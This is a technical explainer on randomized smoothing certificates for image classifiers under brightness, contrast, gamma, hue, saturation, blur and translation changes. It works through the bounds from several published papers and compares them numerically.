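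The shifts can also be drawn from a uniform distribution from $-a$ to $a$, which gives a radius of $a(2p_A - 1)$. At the same standard deviation of 0.4 and a vote share of 90%, the radius is 0.55, compared with 0.51 for the normal distribution. But it can never exceed $a$, which is 0.69 here, even if all the votes agree. An exponential distribution gives a larger radius, 0.64, but it produces only positive shifts, so its certificate covers only brightening. It would suit a camera that can overexpose but not underexpose. Li and colleagues use it for blur, which has no negative settings.

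### Why one random number works better than 150,528

When all 100,000 votes agree, brightness noise certifies a brightness shift of up to 1.52. Independent noise in each pixel, with the same standard deviation, certifies a ball of radius 1.52, but that ball only contains brightness shifts of up to 0.004, so the brightness noise certifies a shift almost 400 times as large.

The difference is how much the two bell curves overlap. Independent noise averages out over the picture's 150,528 values, so its mean has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The noisy copies therefore all have nearly the same overall brightness, and the vote gives almost no information about brighter versions. The original and a version brightened by 0.4 are separated by 388 standard deviations of the noise. With random brightness shifts they are separated by only one, so most of the shifted copies that are likely for one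 picture are also likely for the other.

Pixel noise also lowers accuracy more than brightness noise does. Cohen and colleagues report a clean accuracy on ImageNet of 67% with a standard deviation of 0.25 and 44% with a standard deviation of 1. With Li and colleagues' brightness noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.4, accuracy was still 72.2%, because a network, like a person, can still recognise a cat in a picture that is too dark.

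### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still fail at some setting inside the certified range, so a developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier to save time has no guarantee.

The deployed system also has to run its own vote for every prediction. Near the edge of the certified range, the true vote share may be barely above one half, so a small sample can give the wrong class or lead to abstention. Further inside the range, a small sample is enough. In the earlier example, where a shift of 0.3 leaves $c$ with at least 70% of the votes, the probability that $c$ fails to win a majority of 100 votes is less than 1 in 10,000.

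The certificate also works on pictures that someone may already have altered. Suppose a user receives a picture, finds that $R$ is above 0.4, and trusts that nobody has shifted its brightness by more than 0.4. The unknown original then lies within the certified range of the received picture, so the classifier gives both the same label. Fischer and colleagues stress that this reasoning fails for rotation, because turning a picture back does not restore the original.

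With 100,000 samples, reducing the chance of error per picture from 0.1% to 0.0001% raises the vote share needed for a range of 0.4 only from 84.5% to 84.7%.

### Lowering the number of samples

The main drawback is running time. Certifying one ImageNet picture for brightness took Li and colleagues 45 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 4.4 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 2.1 seconds for MNIST.

Much of that effort goes into measuring $R$ precisely, which is unnecessary for a user who only wants to know whether it exceeds 0.4. The table above shows that 1,000 samples are enough if 87.7% of the votes agree. Most of the certified ImageNet pictures probably meet that condition. When Li and colleagues extended the range from 0.4 to 0.5, which requires a vote share of at least 89%, certified accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points. A hundredth of the samples would therefore have certified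 nearly as many pictures.

Several methods exploit this. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for how much the radius shrinks with fewer samples, which helps to choose the number of samples in advance. *RRISE* surveys other methods, which use fewer samples for easy images or stop sampling as soon as the bound is good enough. Early stopping needs a bound that accounts for repeated checks, because each time an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound is recomputed, a lucky run of samples has another chance to produce a false certificate.

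Two methods from 2026 change what the guarantee means. One of them, *RRISE*, trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the unaltered picture, then subtracts a safety margin measured on a separate set of pictures. One pass through this network replaces up to 10,000 noisy passes through the classifier, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling. The method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 pictures, because the second network must first be prepared.

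*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a quick check on a single noisy copy, and uses unlabelled pictures to set how strict the check must be. On ImageNet, this reduced the number of forward passes per picture from 2,000 to 51, with 50 of them used to choose the label. The share of pictures that passed fell from 70% to 56%. Running the full procedure on every picture that failed the quick check raised the share to 72%, but required an average of 829 forward passes per picture.

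The drawback in both cases is that the error probability no longer applies to each picture separately. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow an average of up to 5% of pictures to pass the check even though an attacker has changed their label. These errors may concentrate in one class or one kind of picture, such as night scenes. The ordinary procedure rules that out because its 0.1% error probability holds for every picture.

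Both methods were built for pixel noise, and neither paper tests brightness. The saving would matter less for brightness, because an ordinary certificate from 1,000 brightness shifts should take about half a second per ImageNet picture on Li and colleagues' hardware, and it keeps the guarantee for each picture.

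## Smoothing over contrast, gamma and several parameters at once

The brightness certificate works because successive brightness shifts add. Successive contrast factors and gamma exponents multiply instead. For example, halving the contrast twice leaves a quarter of the original contrast, and $(x^{\gamma})^{\beta} = x^{\gamma\beta}$.

### Turning multiplication into addition

A logarithm turns products into sums, so the smoothed classifier can draw a random $a = \ln\beta$ from a normal distribution and raise the picture to the power $e^a$. If an attacker has already applied an exponent $\gamma$, the logarithm of the combined exponent is $\ln\gamma + a$. The brightness certificate then applies to $\ln\gamma$ unchanged:

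$$e^{-R} < \gamma < e^{R}, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma = 0.4$ and 90% of the votes, $R$ is 0.51 and the interval runs from 0.60 to 1.67. The same interval holds for a contrast factor $e^k$, since $k$ is the logarithm of that factor.

The two ends of the certified contrast range are reciprocals of each other, whereas people usually state contrast ranges as equal percentages up and down. For factors between 0.6 and 1.4, $k$ runs from −0.511 to 0.336, so the lower end determines the share of the votes required for the certificate. With $\sigma = 0.4$, that share is 89.9%, while the upper end alone would require only 80.0%. Brightness shifts of up to 0.4 require 84.1% at the same $\sigma$.

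### Rayleigh smoothing

Muravev and Petiushko draw the exponent itself at random, from a Rayleigh distribution, which produces only positive numbers. They set its scale so that half of the exponents lie below 1. (Setting the mean to 1 instead gave worse certificates on CIFAR-10.) The probability of an exponent below $z$ is then

$$F(z) = 1 - 2^{-z^2}.$$

The proof follows the same pattern as for brightness. Suppose the attacker darkens the picture with some $\gamma$ above 1. The worst base classifier answers $c$ for every exponent up to a threshold $t$ and is wrong above it, where $F(t) = p_A$. On the darkened picture, a random exponent $\beta$ has the effect of $\gamma\beta$ on the original, so $c$ gets the votes with $\beta < t/\gamma$. That is more than half of them as long as $t/\gamma$ is above the median, which is 1, so the label is safe for $\gamma < t$. For $\gamma$ below 1, the worst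 classifier is wrong only for exponents below some threshold. Solving for both thresholds gives

$$\sqrt{\log_2 \frac{1}{p_A}} \;<\; \gamma \;<\; \sqrt{\log_2 \frac{1}{1-p_A}}.$$

For $p_A = 0.9$ the two logarithms are 0.152 and 3.322, so the interval runs from 0.39 to 1.82. A tenth of the random exponents lie below this interval and a tenth above it.

The next table compares these intervals with those from normal noise on $\ln\beta$ with standard deviation 0.64, chosen so that the logarithms have the same spread in both cases.

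| Vote share | Rayleigh | Normal noise on the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.85 to 1.18 |
| 90% | 0.39 to 1.82 | 0.44 to 2.27 |
| 99% | 0.12 to 2.58 | 0.22 to 4.45 |
| 99.9% | 0.04 to 3.16 | 0.14 to 7.25 |

Except at low vote shares, the Rayleigh interval extends further towards 0, where pictures get brighter, and less far towards large exponents than the interval for normal noise, so the better choice depends on the range to be certified. Certifying exponents from 0.5 to 2 takes 93.8% of the votes with Rayleigh noise and 86.0% with normal noise. Certifying only brightening, from 0.25 to 1, takes 95.8% with Rayleigh noise and 98.5% with normal noise.

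These comparisons assume that the base classifier wins the same vote share under both kinds of noise, which can only be tested by experiment. On CIFAR-10, Muravev and Petiushko found that Rayleigh noise certified more pictures at small exponents than normal, Laplace or uniform noise on the logarithm. Drawing $1/\beta$ from the Rayleigh distribution moved the advantage to large exponents, but the certificates there were worse than the original ones at small exponents. They attribute this to large exponents darkening pictures so strongly that different pictures become nearly identical. For example, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.93 with an exponent of 0.1 but 0.001 with an exponent of 10.

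The scale of the Rayleigh distribution cancels out of the interval, so there is no equivalent of $\sigma$ to widen or narrow it. Muravev and Petiushko leave the search for an adjustable family of distributions to later work. The Weibull distribution would work, because raising a Rayleigh variable to a fixed power gives a Weibull variable and the same proof applies. With Weibull shape $s$, the square roots in the interval become $s$-th roots. At 90% of the votes, the interval is 0.62 to 1.35 for $s = 4$ and 0.15 to 3.32 for $s = 1$.

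### What smoothing adds to training

Researchers nearly always combine smoothing with augmentation, training the base classifier on randomly altered pictures. To separate the two effects, Muravev and Petiushko compared an undefended classifier, one trained with gamma augmentation, and a smoothed one. For each picture, they moved the gamma exponent away from 1 in small steps, usually of 0.01, until the classifier mislabelled it. The augmented and smoothed classifiers withstood almost equally large changes. They conclude that smoothing provides certificates but slows predictions and hardly changes the classifier's actual robustness.

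If that holds generally, the robustness comes from the training, and smoothing makes it provable. Someone who wants good accuracy in changing light but doesn't need a guarantee can train with augmentation and skip the thousands of predictions per picture that smoothing requires.

The augmented network may still fail in intervals too narrow for steps of 0.01 to find, and an attacker could find these failures by searching for them. The smoothed classifier can't fail inside its certified range, so the experiment doesn't show that the two classifiers are interchangeable. The comparison also covers only one kind of change, and it excludes ImageNet because of the computation required.

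### Brightness and contrast together

For the joint change, Li and colleagues use the exponential form, $e^k(x + b')$. Suppose an attacker applies it, and the smoothed classifier then adds a random shift $\varepsilon_b$ and multiplies by a random factor $e^{\varepsilon_k}$. The result is

$$e^{\varepsilon_k}\big(e^k(x + b') + \varepsilon_b\big) = e^{k + \varepsilon_k}\big(x + b' + e^{-k}\varepsilon_b\big).$$

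The right-hand side is a single brightness and contrast change of the original picture, so the transformation is resolvable. It isn't additive, because $\varepsilon_b$ is multiplied by $e^{-k}$. If the attacker has reduced the contrast to 0.6, a random shift of 0.3 equals a shift of 0.5 in the original picture, since $0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5$.

The attacker therefore moves the distribution of random settings by $(k, b')$ and changes its spread in the brightness direction by a factor of $e^{-k}$. The usual radius formula accounts only for the move. Li and colleagues could not solve the expressions that result from treating both changes at once, so they treat them one after the other. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the random $k$ and $\tau$ that of the random brightness shift.

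Their Lemma 2 deals with the change in spread. Suppose $c$ has a vote share of at least $p$ under the original noise, and let $Z$ be a standard normal variable. If $k \le 0$, find the number $z$ for which $P(|Z| < z) = p$. Under the noise with the new spread, the share of $c$ is then at least

$$\tilde p = P\big(|Z| < e^k z\big).$$

If $k > 0$, both inequalities are reversed, so $z$ satisfies $P(|Z| > z) = p$ and the bound is $P(|Z| > e^k z)$. Both can be computed from $\Phi$, because $P(|Z| < z) = 2\,\Phi(z) - 1$.

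Lowering the contrast widens the noise, so very dark and very bright copies become more common, and the worst base classifier is wrong on exactly those copies. Raising the contrast narrows the noise, so the worst base classifier is instead wrong on the copies with the smallest shifts.

Lemma 3 deals with the move. With the adjusted share $\tilde p_A$, and all other votes assigned to one rival label, the prediction stays the same if

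$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{k}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{b'}{e^{-k}\tau}\right)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_A).$$

This is the brightness certificate with a two-dimensional distance, where each parameter is measured in standard deviations of its own noise. For a range stated as $(1+c)x + b$, the second term simplifies to $b/\tau$, because $b' = e^{-k}b$ and the factor $e^{-k}$ cancels.

### Two corners of the square

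Take $c$ and $b$ between −0.4 and 0.4, with both standard deviations at 0.4. At the corner $c = -0.4$, $b = 0.4$, the calculation runs backwards from Lemma 3:

1. The contrast setting is $k = \ln 0.6 = -0.511$, or 1.277 standard deviations. The brightness shift is exactly one.
2. The distance is $\sqrt{1.277^2 + 1^2} = 1.622$, so the adjusted share must exceed $\Phi(1.622) = 0.948$.
3. To undo Lemma 2, take $\Phi^{-1}\big((1 + 0.948)/2\big) = 1.940$ and divide by $e^k = 0.6$, which gives 3.233.
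4. The original share must therefore exceed $2\,\Phi(3.233) - 1 = 0.9988$.

At the opposite contrast setting, the requirement is much lower.

| | $c = -0.4$, $b = 0.4$ | $c = 0.4$, $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | −0.511 | 0.336 |
| $b'$ | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| Brightness noise after the change in spread | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 1.622 | 1.307 |
| Adjusted share needed | 0.948 | 0.904 |
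| Original share needed | 0.9988 | 0.932 |

With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, a picture can have about 90 dissenting votes and still get a certificate at the harder corner, compared with about 15,500 for brightness alone. With fewer than about 5,600 samples, even a unanimous vote is not enough, so the sample count can't be cut to 1,000 here as it could for brightness.

Most of this strictness comes from treating the change in spread and the shift separately. The worst classifier for the change in spread errs at both extremes of brightness, while the worst for the shift errs on only one side, so no single classifier is the worst case for both. Comparing the original and altered noise distributions directly, by numerical integration, gives the exact requirement at this corner. It is about 98.3%, which allows roughly 14 times as many dissenting votes as 99.88%.

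More noise also lowers the required vote share, as it does for brightness. With both standard deviations at 0.6, the required share under the two lemmas is 98.6%. In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, increasing both standard deviations from 0.3 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 58.4% to 65.0% for contrast changes of up to 40%, but lowered clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.6%.

### Covering the whole square

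In terms of $c$ and $b$, the corners of the square are the hardest settings to certify. The distance $\sqrt{(k/\sigma)^2 + (b/\tau)^2}$ grows as $k$ or $b$ moves away from 0, and the adjusted share falls as $k$ moves away from 0. The sign of $b$ makes no difference, so the two corners in the table are the hardest settings for negative and positive $c$, and a vote share above 99.88% certifies the whole square.

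The appendix by Li and colleagues instead states the range as a rectangle in $k$ and $b'$, with $|k| \le k_0$ and $|b'| \le b_0$. For a fixed $b'$, the brightness term in Lemma 3 shrinks as $k$ falls below 0 while the contrast term grows, so the hardest setting may not be at a corner. They replace $e^{-k}$ with the smaller of $e^{-k}$ and 1, which makes the condition stricter for negative $k$. The distance then grows with both $|k|$ and $|b'|$, so it is enough to check $(k_0, b_0)$ and $(-k_0, b_0)$.

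To contain the square in $c$ and $b$, the rectangle needs $k_0 = 0.511$ and $b_0 = 0.667$. The stricter condition at its lower corner then requires a vote share of 99.992%, which 100,000 samples can establish only if every vote agrees. When a range is given in $c$ and $b$, it is therefore better to check the corners in those parameters.

### Bounding the vote share along a path

Each new combination of changes would need its own pair of lemmas. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, replace them with a numerical procedure for any resolvable transformation. (A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit on how fast it can change.) They follow the vote share $h$ as the attacker's setting $\beta$ moves along a path from the unaltered picture, and bound how fast it can change:

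1. At a given $\beta$, draw random copies and calculate for each one how quickly its probability density rises or falls, in relative terms, when $\beta$ moves a little further along the path.
2. Sort the copies by this number. The base classifier whose vote share changes fastest gives its votes for $c$ to the copies at the top of the list, until they make up a share $h$. Adding up their numbers and dividing by the size of the whole sample gives the fastest possible change.
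3. Repeat this on a grid of settings, and bound the results by a product $p(h)\,g(\beta)$, in which one factor depends only on the vote share and the other only on the setting.
4. Integrate $g$ along the path to get $\hat g(\beta)$, and integrate $1/p$ to get a function $\xi(h)$.

The picture has a certificate for $\beta$ if

$$\hat g(\beta) < \xi\!\left(\tfrac12\right) - \xi(1 - p_A).$$

The left-hand side measures how far along the path $\beta$ is, and the right-hand side measures how far the attacker must go before the share of wrong votes can grow from $1 - p_A$ to one half.

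For brightness, the procedure reproduces the known radius. The vote share $h$ can change by at most $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(h))/\sigma$ per unit of brightness, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. With $\sigma = 0.4$, a shift of 0.01 can lower a vote share of 90% by at most about 0.44 percentage points, and one near 50% by about 1.0. The shifts needed to lower the share from 90% to 50% add up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 0.51$.

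Since $g$ is never negative, $\hat g$ never decreases along the path, so one check at the end certifies every setting along it. A square contains many such paths, one to each point on its edge, and the largest $\hat g$ on the edge determines whether the whole square is certified. That value is the same for every picture, so each picture only requires counting votes. For contrast with brightness on ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues spent 170 seconds preparing the functions and 1,350 seconds certifying 500 pictures.

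The method also handles pairs that the two lemmas don't cover, such as gamma with contrast. Applying functions of the form $e^k x^\gamma$ twice gives another function of the same form, so the pair is resolvable. Korzh and colleagues certified 62% of ImageNet test images for gamma exponents between 0.8 and 1.4 combined with contrast factors between 0.6 and 2.

### How much the estimates weaken the proof

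The theorem needs true upper limits on the rate of change, but the procedure only estimates them. The 0.1% chance of error covers only the vote count, so possible errors in $\hat g$ or $\xi$ add to it.

The error analysis by Korzh and colleagues doesn't close this gap. They cite a standard inequality that bounds how far a sample's distribution function can be from the true one. With a 0.1% chance of failure, about 38,000 samples are enough to keep the difference within 0.01 everywhere, and 3.8 million to keep it within 0.001. But the second step of the procedure uses the inverse of the distribution function, and they acknowledge that the inequality doesn't bound the error in the inverse. In their other estimates, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ samples. These estimates rely on large-sample approximations and an unknown density, so they don't give a guaranteed bound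 for a particular $M$.

The grid is a separate source of error, because $p(h)$ should be the largest value over all settings and a grid may miss it. If $p$ is too small, $1/p$ is too large and the certificate covers more than it should. The authors' plots for contrast with brightness show $\xi$ rising as the grid gets coarser. A coarser grid also raised $\hat g$, which errs on the safe side, but they observed this only in an example. They consider the remaining differences insignificant, and the certification condition includes no safety margin.

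The resulting certificates are probably close to correct, but they lack the guaranteed error probability of ordinary smoothing certificates. A simple test, which needs no new votes, would be to increase $\hat g$ by a few percent and count how many certificates still hold. For contrast with brightness, the number calculated in the first step is a quadratic polynomial in two normal variables, so numerical integration could replace sampling and bound the number's average with a strict error limit.

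Higher certified accuracy can also come from something other than a better bound. For gamma exponents between 1 and 2 on ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues report 66% for their method and 54% for Muravev and Petiushko's. The Rayleigh interval is the widest that the vote share alone can justify, because the threshold classifier in its proof fails just outside it. The difference must therefore come from the training, the choice of noise or the estimation error. For contrast and brightness together, Korzh and colleagues report 62% against 59% for the two lemmas, and a better bound could explain that gain.

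### Adding translation or blur

A single resolvable transformation can combine brightness and contrast changes with Gaussian blur and translation (shifting the image horizontally or vertically). The proof assumes that mirrored pixels fill the gap a translation leaves, because filling it with black would break the rule that two translations in a row must equal a single translation. Blur and translation each commute with the brightness and contrast changes, so it doesn't matter whether they come before or after them.

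Every added parameter reduces the margin. A translation, for example, adds a squared term to the distance in Lemma 3. At the corner $c = -0.4$, $b = 0.4$, with the same colour noise as before, the true share of dissenting votes can be at most 122 in 100,000 for certification. Adding a translation of one standard deviation of its noise raises the distance from 1.62 to 1.91 and lowers this limit to 26 in 100,000.

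With the exponential distribution that Li and colleagues use for blur, here with rate $\lambda$, the condition for blur up to $w$ and a distance $r$ from the other parameters becomes

$$1 - \tilde p_A < e^{-\lambda w}\,\big(1 - \Phi(r)\big).$$

If $w$ equals the average random blur, the factor $e^{-\lambda w}$ is 0.37. Adding this blur, but not the translation, to the colour changes lowers the limit from 122 to about 10 in 100,000.

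The base classifier's task is also harder, because it must recognise copies with all the changes at once. The ImageNet results of Li and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the two effects, since empirical robust accuracy reflects the harder task but not the stricter proof. Adding contrast to brightness lowered empirical accuracy by only 2 points, to 68.4%, but lowered certified accuracy by 8.6 points, to 61.4%, so most of the certified loss probably comes from the proof. When translation and blur were also added, empirical accuracy was 47.4% and certified accuracy 32.8%, even with colour changes of only 20%, so the classifier itself had become much less accurate.

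Korzh and colleagues saw a more extreme case, certifying only 9% of ImageNet images for contrast factors between 0.8 and 1.2 with translations of up to 25 pixels. They call the classifier "over smoothed" because the correct label often got less than half the votes, which rules out a certificate at any range. Yet they certified 46% for brightness shifts of up to 0.2 with translations of up to 56 pixels, and it is unclear why the figure for contrast is so much lower.

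## Hue, saturation and changes that do not combine neatly

Hue shifts add together, as brightness shifts do. Rotating every hue in a picture by 50° and then by 30° is the same as rotating them by 80°, and totals wrap around at 360°. A hue shift keeps each pixel's largest and smallest values, so no value can leave the allowed range and the proof needs no assumption about clipping. Grey pixels have no hue, so they don't change. Saturation is harder because software clips it at 0 and 1, and because nothing can restore the colours of a picture that has turned grey.

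### Normal noise on the colour wheel

The brightness certificate also works for hue, with an angle replacing $b$. The smoothed classifier rotates the hue by a random angle from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its label stays the same for every shift smaller than $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ in either direction. With $\sigma = 60°$ and 90% of the votes, $R$ is $60° \times 1.28$, or about 77°.

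Some random angles go past 180° and wrap round the circle. The proof still holds because it covers any base classifier on an infinite line of angles, including real classifiers, whose answers repeat every 360°. But the certified range is smaller than it needs to be, since the worst classifier on the line is wrong at every angle above a threshold, including 360°, where the image is the same as the original. Using the wrapped distribution in the calculation extends the certified range for a class with 90% of the votes from 77° to about 81°.

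The gain is larger for a certificate that covers every hue, meaning shifts of up to 180° either way. Because 180° is three standard deviations, the formula requires 99.87% of the votes. On the circle, the worst classifier is wrong only within 40.5° of the opposite hue. Half the votes for a picture shifted by 180° fall in this interval, but only 2.0% of those for the original do, so 98.0% is enough.

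Unclipped brightness and contrast changes of the form $(1+c)x + b$ do not change any pixel's hue, and applying them before or after a hue shift gives the same result. One certificate can therefore cover all three changes, with the square of the hue shift, measured in standard deviations, as an extra term in the distance formula of Li and colleagues.

### Averaging over the whole colour wheel

If the random angle is uniform over the full 360°, a picture and all its hue-shifted versions produce exactly the same mix of random copies, so the smoothed classifier gives them all the same label. The winning label only has to lead the others, whatever its share of the votes, and sampling is needed only to find out which label leads.

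Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. They rotated the hue of each picture by one random angle and used the network's single prediction, without a vote. Accuracy was highest, at 87.9%, when the hues of the training pictures were also rotated by random angles from the whole circle. Shifting the hues beforehand by any amount does not change the accuracy.

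The figure is a lower bound from 100,000 samples, with a 0.1% chance of error. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the samples presumably reuse them. A bound for unseen images would be up to 0.7 points lower.

A vote over the labels of each picture's random copies would turn this average into certificates for single pictures. The vote can give the wrong label only if at least half of a picture's copies are mislabeled. Since 12.1% of all copies are mislabeled, this can happen for at most 24.2% of the pictures. The voting classifier is therefore right at every hue on at least 75.8% of the pictures, and probably on many more.

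The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for ImageNet. Zimmerli and colleagues drew hue shifts uniformly from the whole circle, so each of their tests amounts to one vote of a classifier that averages over the full circle. Their error rates were 7.7% to 16.1%, so this averaging, without retraining, should keep the right label on at least 68% to 85% of the pictures that a classifier originally got right, depending on the classifier.

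The more the label depends on colour, the more hue invariance reduces accuracy. A fully hue-invariant classifier must give the same label to photographs of a red, a yellow and a green lamp that differ only in hue, so it can be right about at most one of the three. Narrow noise avoids this problem. With $\sigma = 10°$, 100,000 unanimous votes certify hue shifts of up to about 38° in either direction, and red and yellow remain easy to tell apart.

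A classifier can also ignore hue without sampling if it receives only the largest and smallest channel value of each pixel. No hue shift can change this input, so the guarantee is deterministic and takes a single prediction. But the classifier can't tell whether two parts of a picture have the same hue or opposite ones. Full-circle averaging preserves that difference because it rotates all the hues together.

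### Saturation

Mohapatra and colleagues add a number to the saturation and limit the result to between 0 and 1. If two pixels have saturations of 0.5 and 0.2, adding 0.6 gives 1.0 and 0.8, because the first pixel reaches the limit. Subtracting 0.6 then gives 0.4 and 0.2. No single shift changes 0.5 to 0.4 and leaves 0.2 unchanged, so the transformation is not resolvable and the smoothing proof does not apply.

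Multiplying the saturation by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1 is resolvable. Each channel value $x$ becomes $l + f\,(x - l)$, where $l$ is the pixel's HSL lightness. The lightness doesn't change and no value leaves the allowed range, so applying two factors in a row is the same as applying their product once.

The simplest smoothing distribution draws $f$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an attacker has already reduced the saturation to a share $f_0$ of the original. The random copies then have between 0 and $f_0$ of the original saturation. Even if all the wrong votes on the original came from that interval, they would make up at most $(1-p_A)/f_0$ of the votes on the altered picture. The label is safe if this is below one half, or

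$$f_0 > 2\,(1 - p_A).$$

If a label gets 90% of the votes, it stays the same when saturation is reduced to as little as a fifth of its original value. On a logarithmic scale, the saturation noise is the one-sided exponential noise that Li and colleagues use for blur.

Now suppose the user has only the faded picture and wants to know the label of the original. The original also produces random copies that are more vivid than any the faded picture can produce, and in the worst case the base classifier gets all of those wrong. The faded picture's label still wins on the original if $f_0 > 1/(2p_A)$, where $f_0$ is the fraction of saturation kept and $p_A$ is now the vote share on the faded picture. With 90% of the votes, the faded picture must have kept at least 56% of the original saturation. This limit never falls below 50%, even if the vote is unanimous.

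The same inequality covers an attacker who increases saturation by a factor of up to $2p_A$, but only if no pixel's saturation reaches the limit of 1. In HSL, a coloured pixel has full saturation if any of its channels is at 0 or 1. Many photographs contain such pixels, so the certificate will rarely apply to increases in saturation.

At $f_0 = 0$ the picture is grey, and many differently coloured originals have the same grey version. No vote share below 100% certifies this setting. A certificate for it would also require the classifier to give the red and the green lamp the same label if they have the same lightness.

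Where colour doesn't matter, a network can be given only the lightness of each pixel. Hue shifts and HSL saturation changes, including additive ones with limits, don't affect this input, so the network's label is certain to stay the same.

Hue shifts and saturation factors don't interfere with each other, so one certificate can cover both. For a hue shift of up to $\theta$ and a saturation of at least $f_0$, the condition is

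$$1 - p_A < f_0\,\big(1 - \Phi(\theta/\sigma)\big).$$

For hue shifts of up to 30° with $\sigma = 60°$, and with at least 60% of the saturation kept, the right-hand side is $0.6 \times 0.309 = 0.185$, so 81.5% of the votes are enough.

All this follows from published theory, but no smoothing paper up to late 2026 appears to report how many individual pictures its method can certify against hue or saturation changes. The published results for these changes are about average accuracy.

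### Bounding the accuracy over a whole collection

Kumar and colleagues prove how far the accuracy on a collection of pictures can fall when someone alters the pictures, if the alterations are small on average. As with hue, their classifier makes one random change to each picture and returns one answer. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a picture and a version of it that differs by $t$ in the parameter. The chance of a correct answer differs between them by at most $\psi(t)$, the total variation distance between the two smoothing distributions. This is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of outcomes. For normal noise, $\psi(t) = 2\,\Phi(t/2\sigma) - 1$.
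2. The curve $\psi$ flattens as $t$ grows, so the average of $\psi(t)$ over many pictures is at most $\psi$ of the average $t$.
3. If the pictures move by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the accuracy therefore falls by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

The Wasserstein distance between two collections is the smallest average change that turns one into the other. The bound holds for every altered collection within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, so proving it doesn't require measuring the distance. Users still have to judge whether the changes they expect stay within $\varepsilon$.

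An attacker may leave some pictures alone and change others drastically, which a certificate with a fixed range for each picture doesn't allow. But the guarantee doesn't cover any particular picture. The errors may all fall on one class, and the same picture may get different labels on different occasions. Certifying the whole collection takes about 25 seconds, and each prediction needs only one pass through the network.

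The bound also weakens quickly as the shift grows, because it ignores how large each picture's majority is. An average shift of a tenth of a standard deviation can lower accuracy by at most 4 points, but the limit rises to 38 points for a full standard deviation. Suppose 95% of the random copies of every picture get the right label. After a shift of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees an average accuracy of only 57%. The certificate for single pictures guarantees that at least 74% of each picture's copies are still labelled correctly, so a majority vote would get every picture right.

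When the hue noise covers the full circle, $\psi$ is zero, so the 87.9% never falls. The other two changes that Kumar and colleagues tested needed unusual formulas so that successive changes would add together.

Their "colour shift" multiplies red, green and blue by separate powers of two, then divides the whole picture by its largest value. It resembles a change of white balance rather than hue. In one of their main comparisons, the random exponents have a standard deviation of 10, so the strongest channel is on average about eight doublings above the next. A typical random copy therefore shows the picture almost entirely in shades of a single colour.

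They also tried that directly by keeping one randomly chosen channel, scaling its maximum to 1 and setting the other two to zero. No colour shift can affect the result. The average accuracy was 87.1%. Since there are only three possible copies, a user could classify all three instead of sampling. If at least two get the same label, that label is certain to hold under every colour shift. With 12.9% of the copies wrong, at most 19.4% of the pictures can have at least two wrong copies, so at least 80.6% would be both correct and certified.

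Their formula changes saturation and brightness by adding a multiple of the picture's average for each to every pixel, then dividing both by the larger of the two new maxima. Successive changes add up only if they are all increases. A grey pixel gains saturation and takes whatever hue the software assigns to grey, usually red. Raising the saturation alone can also darken the picture, because both quantities are divided by the same number. With noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 12, an average change of 1, which doubles the average saturation before the division, causes a loss of at most 8.3 points. That guarantee is valid for the formula but provides little information about the effect of a photo editor's saturation slider.

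In a later version of the work, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and found similar trends.

### GSmooth: a surrogate network with added noise

Some changes have no convenient formula at all. A hue shift followed by gamma correction is not resolvable, and neither is an additive saturation shift with limits. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, handle such cases by training a second network to imitate the transformation. This surrogate has the form

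$$\tau(\theta, x) = H\big(F_1(\theta) + F_2(x)\big),$$

where $F_1$ encodes the parameter, $F_2$ encodes the picture, and $H$ turns the sum of the two codes into the altered picture. Parameters and pictures therefore meet in a layer where they simply add.

The smoothed classifier draws two kinds of noise: a random parameter with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and random values with standard deviation $\sigma_2$ that it adds in that inner layer. The second kind covers whatever part of the transformation fails to combine. With a linear $F_1$, the radius is

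$$R = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{M^*}, \qquad M^* = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{D^2}{\sigma_2^2}}.$$

Here $D$ measures how differently the inner layer responds to a change already in the picture and to one that enters as a parameter. It is the largest norm, over all attacks in the range, of the difference between the derivative of the attacked picture's code with respect to the attack parameter and the matrix of $F_1$. If $D$ is 0, $R$ is the usual $\sigma_1\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma_1 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.1$, raising $D$ from 0 to 0.4 increases $M^*$ from 2 to 4.5 and reduces the radius at $p_A = 0.9$ from 0.64 to 0.29.

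More inner noise reduces $M^*$ but makes the pictures harder to recognise. For a rotational blur on CIFAR-10, raising $\sigma_2$ from 0.1 to 0.25 cut certified accuracy from 48.4% to 18.3%. Hao and colleagues certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures against pixelation and 25.0% against defocus blur, which earlier smoothing methods could not certify. They also tested the method on brightness combined with contrast, but not on hue or saturation.

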